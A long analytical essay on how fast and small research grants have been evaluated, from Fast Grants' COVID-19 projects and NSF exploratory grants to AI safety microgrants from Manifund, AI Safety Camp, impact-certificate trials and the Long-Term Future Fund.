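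The test's value also depends on what laboratories would have used instead. The University of Illinois had a similar saliva test that skipped the extraction step, although its method was not free for others to copy. Some of the 6.5 million tests probably replaced tests that people would have had anyway, perhaps later or at a higher price. Demand fell as the pandemic faded. The non-profit that had taken over the test was closing and asked the FDA to withdraw the test's authorisation, which the FDA did in May 2026, according to its *Revocation of EUA202097* (2026). An emergency test can be expected to end this way, so the withdrawal does not count against the grant.

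The second project is harder to judge. The largest Fast Grant went to Edward Mills, a health researcher at McMaster University in Canada who helped lead the TOGETHER trial, which tested cheap existing drugs, including the antidepressant fluvoxamine, on COVID-19 patients. Mills told Borthwick that a traditional funder would not have paid for the trial.

In a Brazilian trial, 1,497 COVID-19 patients took either 100 milligrams of fluvoxamine or a placebo twice a day for ten days. Of those on the drug, 79 out of 741 (11%) needed hospital care, compared with 119 out of 756 (16%) on the placebo. *Fluvoxamine for the Early Treatment of COVID-19*, a review of the early trials, explains that "hospital care" included more than six hours in an emergency unit. The risk of being admitted to hospital was 21% lower on the drug, but that difference could have been due to chance.

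At the start of 2022, the grant looked like one of the program's great successes. Borthwick reported that doctors in many countries were prescribing fluvoxamine for COVID-19 and that Ontario and other places had added it to their guidelines. Four months later, the FDA declined to authorise it, calling the data insufficient (Leo and Erman, 2022, *FDA declines to authorize common antidepressant as COVID treatment*).

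More trials did not settle whether fluvoxamine works against COVID-19. A 2023 analysis, *Trial Sequential Analysis and Updated Meta-Analysis of Fluvoxamine on Clinical Deterioration*, pooled six studies and estimated that the drug cut the odds of getting worse by 19%, with a plausible range from a 41% cut to an 11% increase. A year later, *The efficacy and safety of fluvoxamine in patients with COVID-19* concluded that the drug works, especially at 200 milligrams a day or more. The dose is a large part of the dispute. The American ACTIV-6 trial tested 50 milligrams twice a day, half of what the Brazilian patients took, according to *LB1528. Results from ACTIV-6* (McCarthy, 2022).

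Then, in March 2026, a trial with 399 adults in Brazil tested fluvoxamine against lasting fatigue after COVID-19 (*The Effect of Fluvoxamine and Metformin for Fatigue*). After 30 days, patients on the drug were nearly 50% more likely than those on a placebo to report only mild fatigue, according to CIDRAP's *Antidepressant relieves fatigue in people with long COVID, study finds*. Fast Grants does not appear to have paid for that trial, and researchers might have tried the drug without the 2020 grant. Still, a fair valuation of that grant would have gone up, down and perhaps up again over six years. It should also include the other treatments that TOGETHER tested (11 in all by early 2022), since showing that a drug does not work spares patients from taking it.

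These two projects are the ones people talk about, and both came from the 4% of applications that were funded. Several other drug trials that Fast Grants funded in the United States never took place, mostly because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them. Such approvals can take a year even when the funder decides in two days.

### The critics and the founders

David Peterson, a Purdue University sociologist who studies scientific organisations, doubts that projects like Fast Grants will change science much, and does not think they should. In *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023), he calls massive grants to individuals "deeply problematic" and reports that some scientists see the donors as outsiders who want to disrupt science as they disrupted taxis. Other scientists complained that donors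 often give money with little understanding of how different fields work.

The founders answered part of this in an account published two years earlier. They wanted more variety among funders, not to replace the NIH, which they credited with research that made the vaccines possible. They also did not recommend 48-hour decisions for everything. They conceded less on fairness, writing that they had tried to find promising projects quickly rather than "optimize for perfection or fairness". A large share of their grants went to the top 20 universities. They had expected those universities to have plenty of money and were surprised that their scientists did not. Hurried reviewers may also have favoured names they knew, since they could presumably see an applicant's institution even though they did not formally score it.

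Another objection is that none of this was new. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has made quick grants for urgent research since 1990. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, welcomed the new experiments but complained that people who try to improve science usually act on good ideas and intentions "without good evidence" about the results. His criticism seems the most serious, because the founders could have answered it cheaply. They had 6,000 applications and could have sent a few hundred to a second panel to see how often the two panels agreed.

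The founders also argued that failed grants can be a sign of healthy risk-taking, which is true of a program looking for long shots. The argument is less convincing here because the founders say they made the obvious bets.

### The NSF's exploratory grants

The NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER) were closer to cheap speculative bets. They let program officers, the staff who manage grants, fund untested ideas without outside review. In 2009 the agency replaced SGER with two programs that work similarly. EAGER, for early and exploratory ideas, pays up to $300,000, and RAPID, for urgent research, pays up to $200,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Those are small sums for the NSF but many times larger than most cheap bets in AI safety.

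Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander evaluated SGER in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013). According to Good Science Project's *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*, they found that about one grant in ten had led to transformative results. They also found that program officers used the grants much less than they could have.

Funders could judge their programs much sooner if one in ten cheap AI safety bets were a hit than if one in 100 were. The chance that 20 such grants would all miss is 12% in the first case and 82% in the second. But Wagner and Alexander call a result transformative if it changes a field of research, and such a result may be worth far less than 200 times the grant's cost. The one-in-ten rate also needs to be compared with the rate for the NSF's ordinary grants. If the two were the same, the exploratory grants were only cheaper and quicker, which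 would still be worth knowing. And the researchers who asked for SGER money were mostly established scientists, so the rate may be due more to them than to the method.

The praise made little difference at the NSF. Its director had urged program officers in 2009 to spend up to 5% of their budgets on EAGER and RAPID. Together, the two programs stayed below 3% of the agency's budget even in 2020, when the pandemic increased RAPID spending, and their share has since fallen. A plausible explanation is that program officers who skip outside review have nobody to share the blame with if a project fails. The Fast Grants founders noticed similar caution among organisations. Few were willing to support anything so unusual, although individuals gave millions without a single conversation.

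The Experiment Foundation, whose head wrote the NSF essay, makes much smaller grants. In three years it made about 250, mostly under $10,000, with one half-time employee and a few dozen volunteers called science angels. Each angel chooses projects in a field they know, much as Manifund's regrantors do. If the foundation keeps growing at its current rate, it could soon make more grants each year than EAGER does, though for far less money.

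The foundation's director concludes from this that picking early ideas is a separate skill from doing good science, so funders should not simply recruit famous scientists. The director also concludes that a small budget achieves more when divided into many grants. An experienced funder of ambitious research had told the director that larger grants were no more likely to succeed than smaller ones.

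That is a weak argument for small grants. Funders give more money to projects that need more, so a $500,000 clinical trial and a $5,000 pilot can be equally likely to succeed because each has the right budget. It doesn't follow that the trial would have worked with $5,000. The essay is good evidence that one part-time employee can run a program of this size, which matters to small funders. But it is also an appeal for donations, and it gives no figures for how the 250 projects turned out, so it provides no evidence about returns.

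Fast Grants has inspired other programmes. Borthwick mentions Longevity Impetus Grants, which started in 2021 to fund ageing research that other funders would probably reject. In that respect, it is closer to funding long shots in AI safety than Fast Grants was.

### Would more review have chosen better?

The founders of Fast Grants doubted that spending more time on each application would have changed their decisions much. They never tested this, but other researchers have studied how well the NIH's far more thorough reviews predict results.

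In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. The pattern remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers seem to have seen something in the proposals beyond the applicants' track records.

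Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They found that among the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, the score was a poor guide to which projects would produce the most.

The two results are compatible because reviewers can tell good proposals from mediocre ones but have trouble ranking the best. A funder who can support half of all applications mainly needs to reject the weak half. A funder who can support only 4%, like Fast Grants, has to choose among proposals that all look good, where extra review seems to help least.

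So the founders may have been right that more review would have done little good. But the NIH's reviewers had already read long applications before anyone compared their scores, and their difficulty in ranking the best proposals doesn't prove that a few minutes are enough to find those proposals among 6,000. Both studies also cover only funded projects, as the venture capital studies did, so they can't show how often reviewers turn down a future breakthrough. And citations are a rough measure of value. Citation counts would leave out most of what SalivaDirect achieved, for example, because laboratories used it without writing papers.

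If reviewers cannot rank the best proposals, a funder could use a partial lottery. Reviewers only remove the proposals that are not good enough, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has chosen its Explorer Grants, which are for unconventional ideas, this way since 2013. The British Academy began a trial of partial lotteries in 2022 for its small research grants of up to £10,000, about the size of a microgrant.

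The published findings on funding lotteries are mostly about whether researchers accept them. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu et al., 2020) reports a survey of 126 applicants to the New Zealand scheme. For these grants, 63% favoured a lottery and 25% opposed it, but opinion was almost evenly divided for other kinds of grant. Most applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, which is disappointing because saving applicants' time is one of the main arguments for lotteries.

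A lottery also lets a funder measure what its grants changed, an advantage that a funder of speculative bets might value more. Winners and losers are equally good on average, so the funder can follow both groups and compare them. By contrast, Fast Grants had to ask its winners to imagine what would have happened without the money. But if only one project in 100 is a hit, even a few hundred winners and losers would be too few to compare hit rates, and the funder would have to compare a more common outcome, such as finishing the project.

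### Do small grants make researchers bolder?

Funders often hope the form of a grant will change what researchers attempt. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, gave its scientists seven years of funding at a time to encourage them to take more risks. Tham and Myers (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested that idea by surveying professors at about 150 American universities. They asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant, randomly varying its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. The professors then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow from five options: larger projects, more accurate work, faster work, projects further from their current research, and riskier projects.

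Neither the size nor the length of the grant had a detectable overall effect on how often professors chose riskier projects, but a closer look found that tenured professors took more risks when the grant was longer. Larger grants led professors to expand their existing work, while smaller ones led them to start something new.

That is mildly encouraging for small grants, because a new project is a chance to learn whether an idea works. But the smallest grant in the experiment was $100,000, or 20 times the typical microgrant, and professors have salaries, so a recent graduate with $5,000 and no job faces a different choice. The professors were also answering about hypothetical grants, and only about 3% of those Tham and Myers emailed completed the survey. They used random incentives and reminders to correct for the low response rate, which helps but can't fully make up for the missing answers.

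The Fast Grants survey suggests that the conditions attached to funding influence how much risk researchers take. 78% of recipients said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding as they liked, and 44% said they would test more ideas that others consider unlikely. These answers were also hypothetical, and came from people who had just benefited from a flexible grant. The two surveys suggest that a funder who wants bolder work should pay more attention to a grant's conditions than to its size. An AI safety funder can loosen its conditions at no cost by letting recipients change direction without asking permission.

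### What carries over to AI safety?

Speed is the feature of fast science grants that transfers best to AI safety funding. Fast Grants processed thousands of applications in days with 20 part-time reviewers, four part-time staff and some purpose-built software. BlueDot already answers most small requests within about a week, and slower AI safety programs could probably do the same.

Fast Grants' light checking is harder to copy because universities had already done much of the vetting. Every Fast Grants applicant had been hired to run a lab or research program, and their university handled the accounts, contracts and ethics approval. Someone who asks an AI safety fund for $5,000 may have no employer and no published work. The reviewer has to find out whether the applicant can do the job, and nobody else will check whether the experiment is safe. BlueDot's knowledge of its former students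 partly makes up for the missing university checks.

The value of speed is also harder to judge in AI safety than it was in the pandemic. In 2020 governments published Covid deaths every day, so anyone could see the harm a month's delay did. In AI safety, the harm from delay depends on when dangerous systems arrive and whether a particular result would be ready in time, and funders disagree about both.

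The biggest difference between fast grants in science and in AI safety is how well their results can be checked afterwards. By 2024, *A systematic review and meta-analysis, investigating dose and time of fluvoxamine treatment* could draw on seven randomised, placebo-controlled trials. Different teams had run the trials and counted similar outcomes, such as hospital admissions and deaths, so researchers could argue about the drug with some precision. Reviewers still disagreed about the evidence. Some AI safety results can be checked in a similar way. If a researcher publishes the code for an experiment on a small model, another team can repeat it in days, much faster than a clinical trial. But the second team will be measuring how a model behaves in a test, and there is no record of the catastrophes that a better training method prevented. A grant for a video or a musical may produce nothing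 that another team could repeat.

Science funders can also wait longer for results. Stuart Buck, who runs the Good Science Project, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the true impact of research often comes decades later. A funder who expects AI to transform the world within a few years cannot wait that long to learn which grants were good, and has to look for earlier signs.

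## What counts as evidence that a small grant worked?

The research group Timaeus has more of these early signs on public record than most grant recipients. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) reports that four Manifund regrantors gave its founders about $143,000 in 2023 for a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network while it learns. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution. The grant was nearly three times the limit for a cheap speculative bet, but a funder evaluating a past $5,000 grant has to interpret the same kinds of evidence.

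### Finished work and the people who use it

The simplest check is whether the recipient delivered what the proposal promised, but even that can be hard to judge, as a second grant to Timaeus shows. The group requested $670,000 for four projects in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* and received $80,680. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, reported on all four projects in August 2026.

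The group never built its promised detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off in a model. It also skipped a study of how users can overcome a model's safety training with a very long list of examples. It worked on a new kind of safety test but did not publish it, though some ideas went into a paper that UK AISI funded. The fourth project, on training's bias towards simple solutions, became a position paper and led to work that appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026.

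By a strict count, the group delivered one of the four projects it promised. But the donors had paid only 12% of the cost, and the group's priorities had changed as it learned more. Counting promised outputs penalizes grantees who use the money well by dropping a weak idea for a better one. A funder can also make the opposite mistake and credit its grant with everything the group published, even though several other funders were paying too. Hoogland added that someone else had independently built a backdoor detector with a closely related technique. That suggests the idea was good, but also that it would have been developed without this grant.

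When a project is meant to answer a question, the recipient usually decides whether it has been answered. Timaeus's first grant was meant to fund a test of whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. Within months, Timaeus considered the basic premises validated and asked for more money to continue. Richardson, who works for Manifund, agreed that the premises had been validated but admitted to having only a shallow understanding of the research.

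Use by outsiders is harder to exaggerate, because people with no stake in the project have to find it worth their time. Neuronpedia got its first funding, $2,500, through Manifund in July 2023, when it was a game. It later became open tools for studying the insides of neural networks, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use them. That is good evidence that the tools are useful but weaker evidence about safety, because understanding a model better can help a company make it more capable as well as safer. The companies might also have built similar tools themselves.

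Audience figures need more caution. The newsletter ChinaTalk received $37,000 from two regrantors and grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers. Richardson counts it among the program's best grants, but also says it continued on an already strong path. Without an estimate of how much it would have grown anyway, the extra 25,000 subscribers are weak evidence that the grant worked.

### What recipients and experts say

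Recipients know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as what they would have done without the money. The Fast Grants survey relied on recipients' answers, which can be vague or biased by gratitude. Specific answers are easier to believe. Hoogland said that Manifund's money let Timaeus start months earlier than it could have otherwise. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have raised its later money anyway, and also put the gain at several months. These estimates fit the dates, since a $455,000 grant from SFF arrived later the same autumn.

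Rob Long, a philosopher who got $7,200 to study AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs, called his grant "absolutely clutch". He went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs of welfare. Long clearly valued the help, but we can't tell from his remark whether Eleos would exist without it. A funder would learn more by asking applicants beforehand what they will do if rejected, then checking what the rejected ones did.

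Experts can judge the quality of the work directly if they have time to read it. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI supported the second Timaeus grant because the team had carried out its plans well. He had not evaluated the research in depth and did not know the underlying theory well enough to say whether the approach would work, so he asked others not to defer to him on that question. He also disclosed that he advised the team informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's offices, so FAR.AI might earn a little more rent if Timaeus grew.

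Ties between evaluators and grantees are common because the people who understand an obscure project are often the people who helped it. Evan Hubinger, one of the four original regrantors, had mentored Hoogland and was an adviser to Timaeus when it launched. Hubinger's knowledge of the team made the early grant possible, but it also makes Hubinger a poor choice to judge whether the grant worked.

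Experts disagree even about simple projects. Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd gave $9,000 towards an updated survey of AI safety research, which came out in December 2024. Richardson listed it as one of Manifund's three "awesome" grants, though it got about half as many upvotes as the previous edition. Nanda was less enthusiastic.

### Careers and the price of a new researcher

Many small grants are meant to bring people into AI safety, so their funders look at what recipients do next. Joseph Bloom received $25,000 through Manifund in 2023 and now leads work on model transparency at UK AISI. A job like that is easy to verify, but Bloom had already spent six months as an independent researcher before the grant and might have gotten the same job without it.

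AI Safety Camp puts newcomers in small teams that work on a project with a mentor for a few weeks. In a rare attempt to quantify a programme's effect, its organisers commissioned Arb Research to estimate how many participants became AI safety researchers who would not have done so otherwise. Arb surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 of them, about a tenth, replied. Since the happiest and unhappiest participants are the most likely to answer, Arb also traced the publications of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps.

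Of those 101, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project itself or anything that followed from it. Arb removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they could well have made the move without the camp. That left eight people, or 7.9%, whose careers had plausibly changed direction. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the rate is four in 249, or 1.6%. Arb settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

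The organisers proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants. The table shows each budget divided by the number of new researchers. The middle two rows are Arb's own figures, and the outer rows apply the same calculation to the lowest and highest rates in Arb's data.

| Share of participants who become researchers because of the camp | Cost per researcher, $60,000 budget | Cost per researcher, $300,000 budget |
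|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (survey, counting silence as no) | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 20.8% (everyone who began publishing) | $2,900 | $14,400 |

Arb's summary gives a range of $12,000 to $30,000. That range pairs the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high one, which makes sense only if the extra money would make the camp twice as effective. Chance adds more uncertainty, because eight people out of 101 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

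A bigger problem is that Arb had no comparison group. Applicants to a safety camp are already interested in the subject, as Arb acknowledged, and some would have started publishing anyway. Following the applicants who narrowly missed a place would have shown how many. Arb was not disinterested either. Holton and Yagudin disclosed in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and one of them, Gavin Leech, was among the handful of survey respondents who called it pivotal.

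Some of Arb's choices could instead have made its estimate too low, though no one can tell by how much. Arb assumed that established researchers gained nothing from the camp, and it filtered out people with a background in AI even if the camp had turned them towards safety.

Arb compared its figure with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for learning research skills, which cost about $53,000 per person per year. The camp looks cheaper, but it works with people at an earlier stage, and most will need more training and a salary before they produce much. If the same donors have to pay for that too, the camp is only the first part of their total cost.

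Cost per researcher also gives every researcher equal weight. Arb did not try to judge the quality of their work because it considered this too difficult. It named Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, as a typical example of the eight. If a few exceptional people do most of the good in a field, as the argument for hits implies, a camp could be better value at $187,000 if it produced one of them than at $6,000 if it produced none.

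Some estimates, such as *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, try to correct for this by counting "quality-adjusted research years". In a reply to a comment, Holton converted the camp's result into the same unit by assuming that each new researcher does ten such years of work. At $30,000 per researcher, that is 333 years per $1 million. If the average is two years instead, the figure falls to 67 years. Nobody had followed the participants for ten years, so the most important number in the calculation was an assumption.

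### The next funder's money

Follow-on funding is attractive as evidence because it usually arrives within a year or two, is often public, and shows that someone else thought the project was worth funding. Projects that grew out of AI Safety Camp later raised about $600,000, and the median funded project started with $20,000.

Using follow-on funding as evidence favours projects that can grow. A $5,000 experiment that answers its question may never need another grant. Funders also watch each other. If the regrantors' public comments helped Timaeus win its SFF money, as Manifund believes, SFF's decision was partly influenced by theirs, so it would be wrong to count that decision as a second opinion.

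Manifund (2026) nevertheless used follow-on funding to value its first grant to Timaeus, as though the group had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all its donors in 2023. Resolution raised $160 million in 2026, and Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million. This is 53 times the 2023 total, so Manifund valued its regrantors' $143,000 at 53 times that amount, or $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million that all its regranting had cost up to then.

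Manifund had practical reasons for borrowing the investors' method. An investor who finds a good company early ends up with more money to invest, but a donor who finds a good charity early gains little extra influence over later grants. Donors also wait in the hope that someone else will pay, which Manifund calls "funder chicken". And a list of past grants doesn't show how early each one was made. Two donors can both say they supported the research fellowship MATS, but Manifund thinks the first donation to it was worth orders of magnitude more than an extra one today.

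The method does reward people for being early. Whether it says anything about the good a grant has done is another matter.

### Is the stake worth $7.6 million?

The answer depends first on how much of Resolution's $160 million Timaeus deserves credit for. Manifund's regrantors supplied 24% of what Timaeus raised in 2023, so they get credit for 24% of Timaeus's share. That share has to be at least 13.6% for the regrantors' portion to cover the $5.2 million budget.

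The full $160 million is also not guaranteed. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs.

| Timaeus's share of the credit | Value of the stake, counting $160 million | Value of the stake, counting $108 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9 million | $1.3 million |
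| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $5.15 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $12.9 million |

If we use Manifund's own 20% but count only the base amount, the stake falls just short of the budget. Manifund considers 20% conservative, and the list of founders gives it some support. Of the seven people Resolution named, four came from Timaeus, including its head of research, Daniel Murfet. But Geoffrey Irving, to whom the research directors report, came from UK AISI and helped to develop one of the main methods for training AI systems to behave well. If Irving's reputation was what persuaded Coefficient Giving, 5% might be closer. The only way to measure this seems to be to ask Coefficient Giving what it would have paid for each half of the team.

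Manifund also assumed that Timaeus sold the same amount of "impact equity", an imaginary share in the charity's achievements, every year. If donors in 2023 had bought 10% of Timaeus for their $599,700, the whole would have been worth about $6 million, and Manifund's regrantors would have owned 2.4% of it. If $32 million also bought 10% in 2026, the whole was then worth $320 million, and the regrantors' 2.4% was worth $7.6 million.

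In a real company, though, every sale of new shares reduces the fraction that earlier investors hold. Selling another 10% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have cut the regrantors' stake from 2.4% to about 1.7%, worth $5.6 million. If each year's donors had bought more than about 12%, the stake would be worth less than the $5.2 million budget. Another of Manifund's assumptions lowers its estimate of the regrantors' return. It treated all the money from 2023 as a single round, which gives its regrantors the same return as SFF even though they paid first and took more risk.

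None of these adjustments accounts for counterfactual impact. Dividing the credit in proportion to the money doesn't show what the money changed, and according to Manifund's own review, Timaeus would probably have found other funding. If the grant made it five percentage points more likely that Timaeus would be there to join Resolution, it was responsible for 5% of the $32 million, or $1.6 million. It would need to have raised the chance by about 16 points to cover the budget. Coefficient Giving could also have spent the $160 million on other AI safety work, so the gain is only the difference in value between Resolution and that other work.

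A charity's income also doesn't measure what it achieves. When investors value a startup, they estimate its future profits, and they lose money if they are wrong. The $160 million is the cost of work that Resolution has yet to do, and the organisation describes its research program as a set of bets that could all fail. Coefficient Giving is so far the only funder, and it confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. If it has misjudged Resolution, anyone using this calculation would credit Manifund for that mistake.

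Judging a program by its best grant, picked after the fact, is partly defensible because one large success can pay for many failures. Manifund compared the stake with the cost of the whole program, which amounts to valuing every other grant at zero. In its appeal for 2026, Manifund wrote that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". A few successes can show that a program has paid off, if they are valued correctly, but they are much weaker evidence that the next $5 million will. A mediocre funder can get lucky, and the optimizer's curse inflates the estimated value of whichever grant looks best.

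The valuation is still a useful record of who paid first, but it is much too unreliable to show that regranting has earned back its cost.

### Paying for results after seeing them

Under retroactive funding, somebody would actually pay for a result, whereas nobody paid the $7.6 million in Manifund's valuation. A funder waits until a project has finished, decides what the result is worth and pays for it. Projects need money before that, so investors supply it in return for an *impact certificate*, a claim on whatever the funder later pays. The investors carry the risk of failure, and those who choose well end up with more money to put into new projects. Manifund traces the idea to writings by Paul Christiano and Katja Grace and by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

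Scott Alexander and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets tried an impact market in 2023 with projects related to forecasting. Alexander promised to spend at least $20,000 on the results. Investors backed 18 projects, and six months later five judges valued each one. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that Alexander paid the median of the five valuations for each project.

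Only one project made a profit. Max Morawski taught classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, where he expected about ten students and got 60. An investor had bought the whole certificate for $300, so he or she received all the profit when the judges valued it at $7,500. A rougher calculation, based on guesses about how many students would later give money or take useful jobs, had given Alexander a value of about $100,000, but he distrusted the method because it made teaching look vastly better than every other kind of project.

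In total, investors spent $33,220 on work that the judges valued at $21,125. Alexander and Austin Chen, who ran the market with him, then chose to pay more than the median for two projects they especially liked. That raised the total payout to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. The investors had often misjudged what the final buyers wanted. They put $8,000, more than any other project received, into subsidising bets on the prediction market Polymarket, but the judges thought the subsidies added little. Nobody backed the Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts, because its creator wanted investors to value it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges would have paid $6,000 for it.

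The most revealing case was Devansh Mehta's attempt to build a similar market for investigative journalism in India. Four judges gave it fairly low values, but the fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, one of the four regrantors behind the first Timaeus grant, valued it at $50,000. The median was $1,000. The high figure turned out to reflect a 5–10% chance that the project would be worth more than $1 million. Because the project was unfinished, the judges had to predict its future, which retroactive funding is supposed to avoid. Alexander offered Mehta and the main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and a payment of between $0 and $10,000, based on an assessment at the end. He rated the whole experiment four out of ten.

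Later trials had similar trouble. Manifund (2024) reviewed three of them and found no case where certificates led to better funding decisions. In the largest trial, investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects that Alexander's main grant round had not funded. Five funders, including SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to consider awarding prizes a year later, judging each finished project as if it were a new proposal that was certain to succeed. A public account of what they paid is hard to find.

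Few investors took part until Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. Most of them enjoyed it, but some found the auctions and share prices extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit from charity. An essay competition attracted no investors.

Manifund also tried monthly valuations in a $16,000 program for people who used or improved Manifold's prediction market. The evaluators priced only the work done so far, while the owners expected more to come, so nobody accepted an offer until the last round. The evaluators also grew tired of the job, and the final valuations came a month late.

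A simpler scheme would have a large funder repay the small one. A reader commenting on Manifund's valuation suggested that if a project with an early $50,000 grant later wins $500,000, then $50,000 of the new money should go to the first donor. SFF's speculation grants already work similarly. Repayment gives small funders a reason to move first, but it rewards them for predicting what the large funder will like and doesn't show whether the work reduced any risk.

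The best projects in the Manifold program had raised no money in advance, and Manifund concluded that an ordinary prize would have worked just as well. A prize is much easier to explain than a certificate, but it suits people who can afford to do the work first. Someone who needs $5,000 of computing time to start an experiment usually can't afford to do that.

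## How have small AI safety grants turned out?

The most systematic outside check of small AI safety grants is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, from 2021. Sempere looked up what had become of the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. Most were cheap speculative bets. The fund's managers had explained the grants in writing, and the recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

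Sempere, who did not work for the fund, searched Google and two web forums for each recipient and judged the results against what the fund had hoped for. Sempere kept the searches deliberately brief and contacted few of the people involved.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
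| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. People had told Sempere things about those projects without expecting an evaluation.

The success rate depends heavily on which grants are counted. Eleven of the 23 (48%) met or beat expectations, but they received about 40% of the money. Without the six grants that left very little information, the rate is 11 out of 17, or 65%. Counting all 23 plus the five that Sempere skipped, it is 11 out of 28, or 39%. Sempere summarized the success rate as 30 to 40%.

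Of the 28 grants, 11 have no verdict, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 39%, if none of those succeeded, to 79%, if all of them did. Leaving them out of the calculation assumes that they did as well as the other 17. Sempere at first leaned towards counting them as failures, but after following up on some of them, found work that was unpublished or just hard to find. The grants without a verdict were also larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the rest.

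### What counted as a success

Sempere published only two of the individual assessments, because a wrong or harsh verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Some of the fund's managers saw the other 21 and found them at least somewhat useful. Readers can't check those, but the two published examples show how the ratings worked.

Robert Miles, who got $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, did better than expected. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year. Miles also got about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the fund deserves only part of the credit. Sempere also pointed out that the views matter only if they lead to new researchers, donations or some wider change in society, and nobody had measured whether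 they did.

Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism, is one of the 11 successes. It got $50,000 and did as well as expected. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told Sempere that the grant had kept it open until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs. It had since moved online and was running 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere had to rely on this account because the centre's website was in Russian, and thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier.

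The word "expected" is also awkward for long shots. If a grant has a 90% chance of achieving nothing, then nothing is the most likely result, but a reviewer would hardly call that "as successful as expected". Such ratings mostly show whether a project delivered what its supporters described, not whether the value of the successes covered the cost of the failures. Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing but thought it could also mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

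Recipients who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than the others. That suggests a cautious rule for choosing the next grants, which is to let people start unpaid and fund them once they have shown they can do the work. Sempere noted that this rule has drawbacks. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

### The same people a few years later

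Two years is a short time in which to judge some of these projects. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund agreed to pay for a one-day biosecurity summit, run by Tessa Alexanian, and for two years of postdoctoral research at Harvard by the psychologist Lucius Caviola. Anyone could soon check whether the summit had taken place, but Caviola's two years could only just have ended when Sempere looked for results.

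The effects of grants on careers take even longer to see. Oliver Habryka backed Alex Turner despite doubts about the research, and Turner later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Habryka's judgement of Turner looks good now, but Turner was already doing a doctorate when the grant was made, so it may have changed Turner's career very little.

The fund's later grants are also some evidence of how earlier ones turned out, because managers would probably not pay for more of someone's work if it had disappointed them. By late 2021 the LTFF had already funded research by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues recommended another $50,000 for Wentworth, which a private donor paid, and gave $45,000 to someone who wanted to be Wentworth's apprentice. That is a strong endorsement, but it comes from the people who had originally picked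 Wentworth.

The same report covers 34 grants and mentions the result of one. Nick Wilson, a professor of public health in New Zealand, got $27,000 to study which islands could survive a catastrophe that blocks out the sun. Wilson's team found that some islands could probably grow enough food in a nuclear winter, but that food alone might not sustain a technological society if trade broke down. Anson Ho, a recent physics graduate, got one of the smallest grants, $4,800, to study how fast AI might take off. Ho later joined Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. As with Turner, nobody knows how much the grant contributed to that.

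### What is known about the LTFF's other grants

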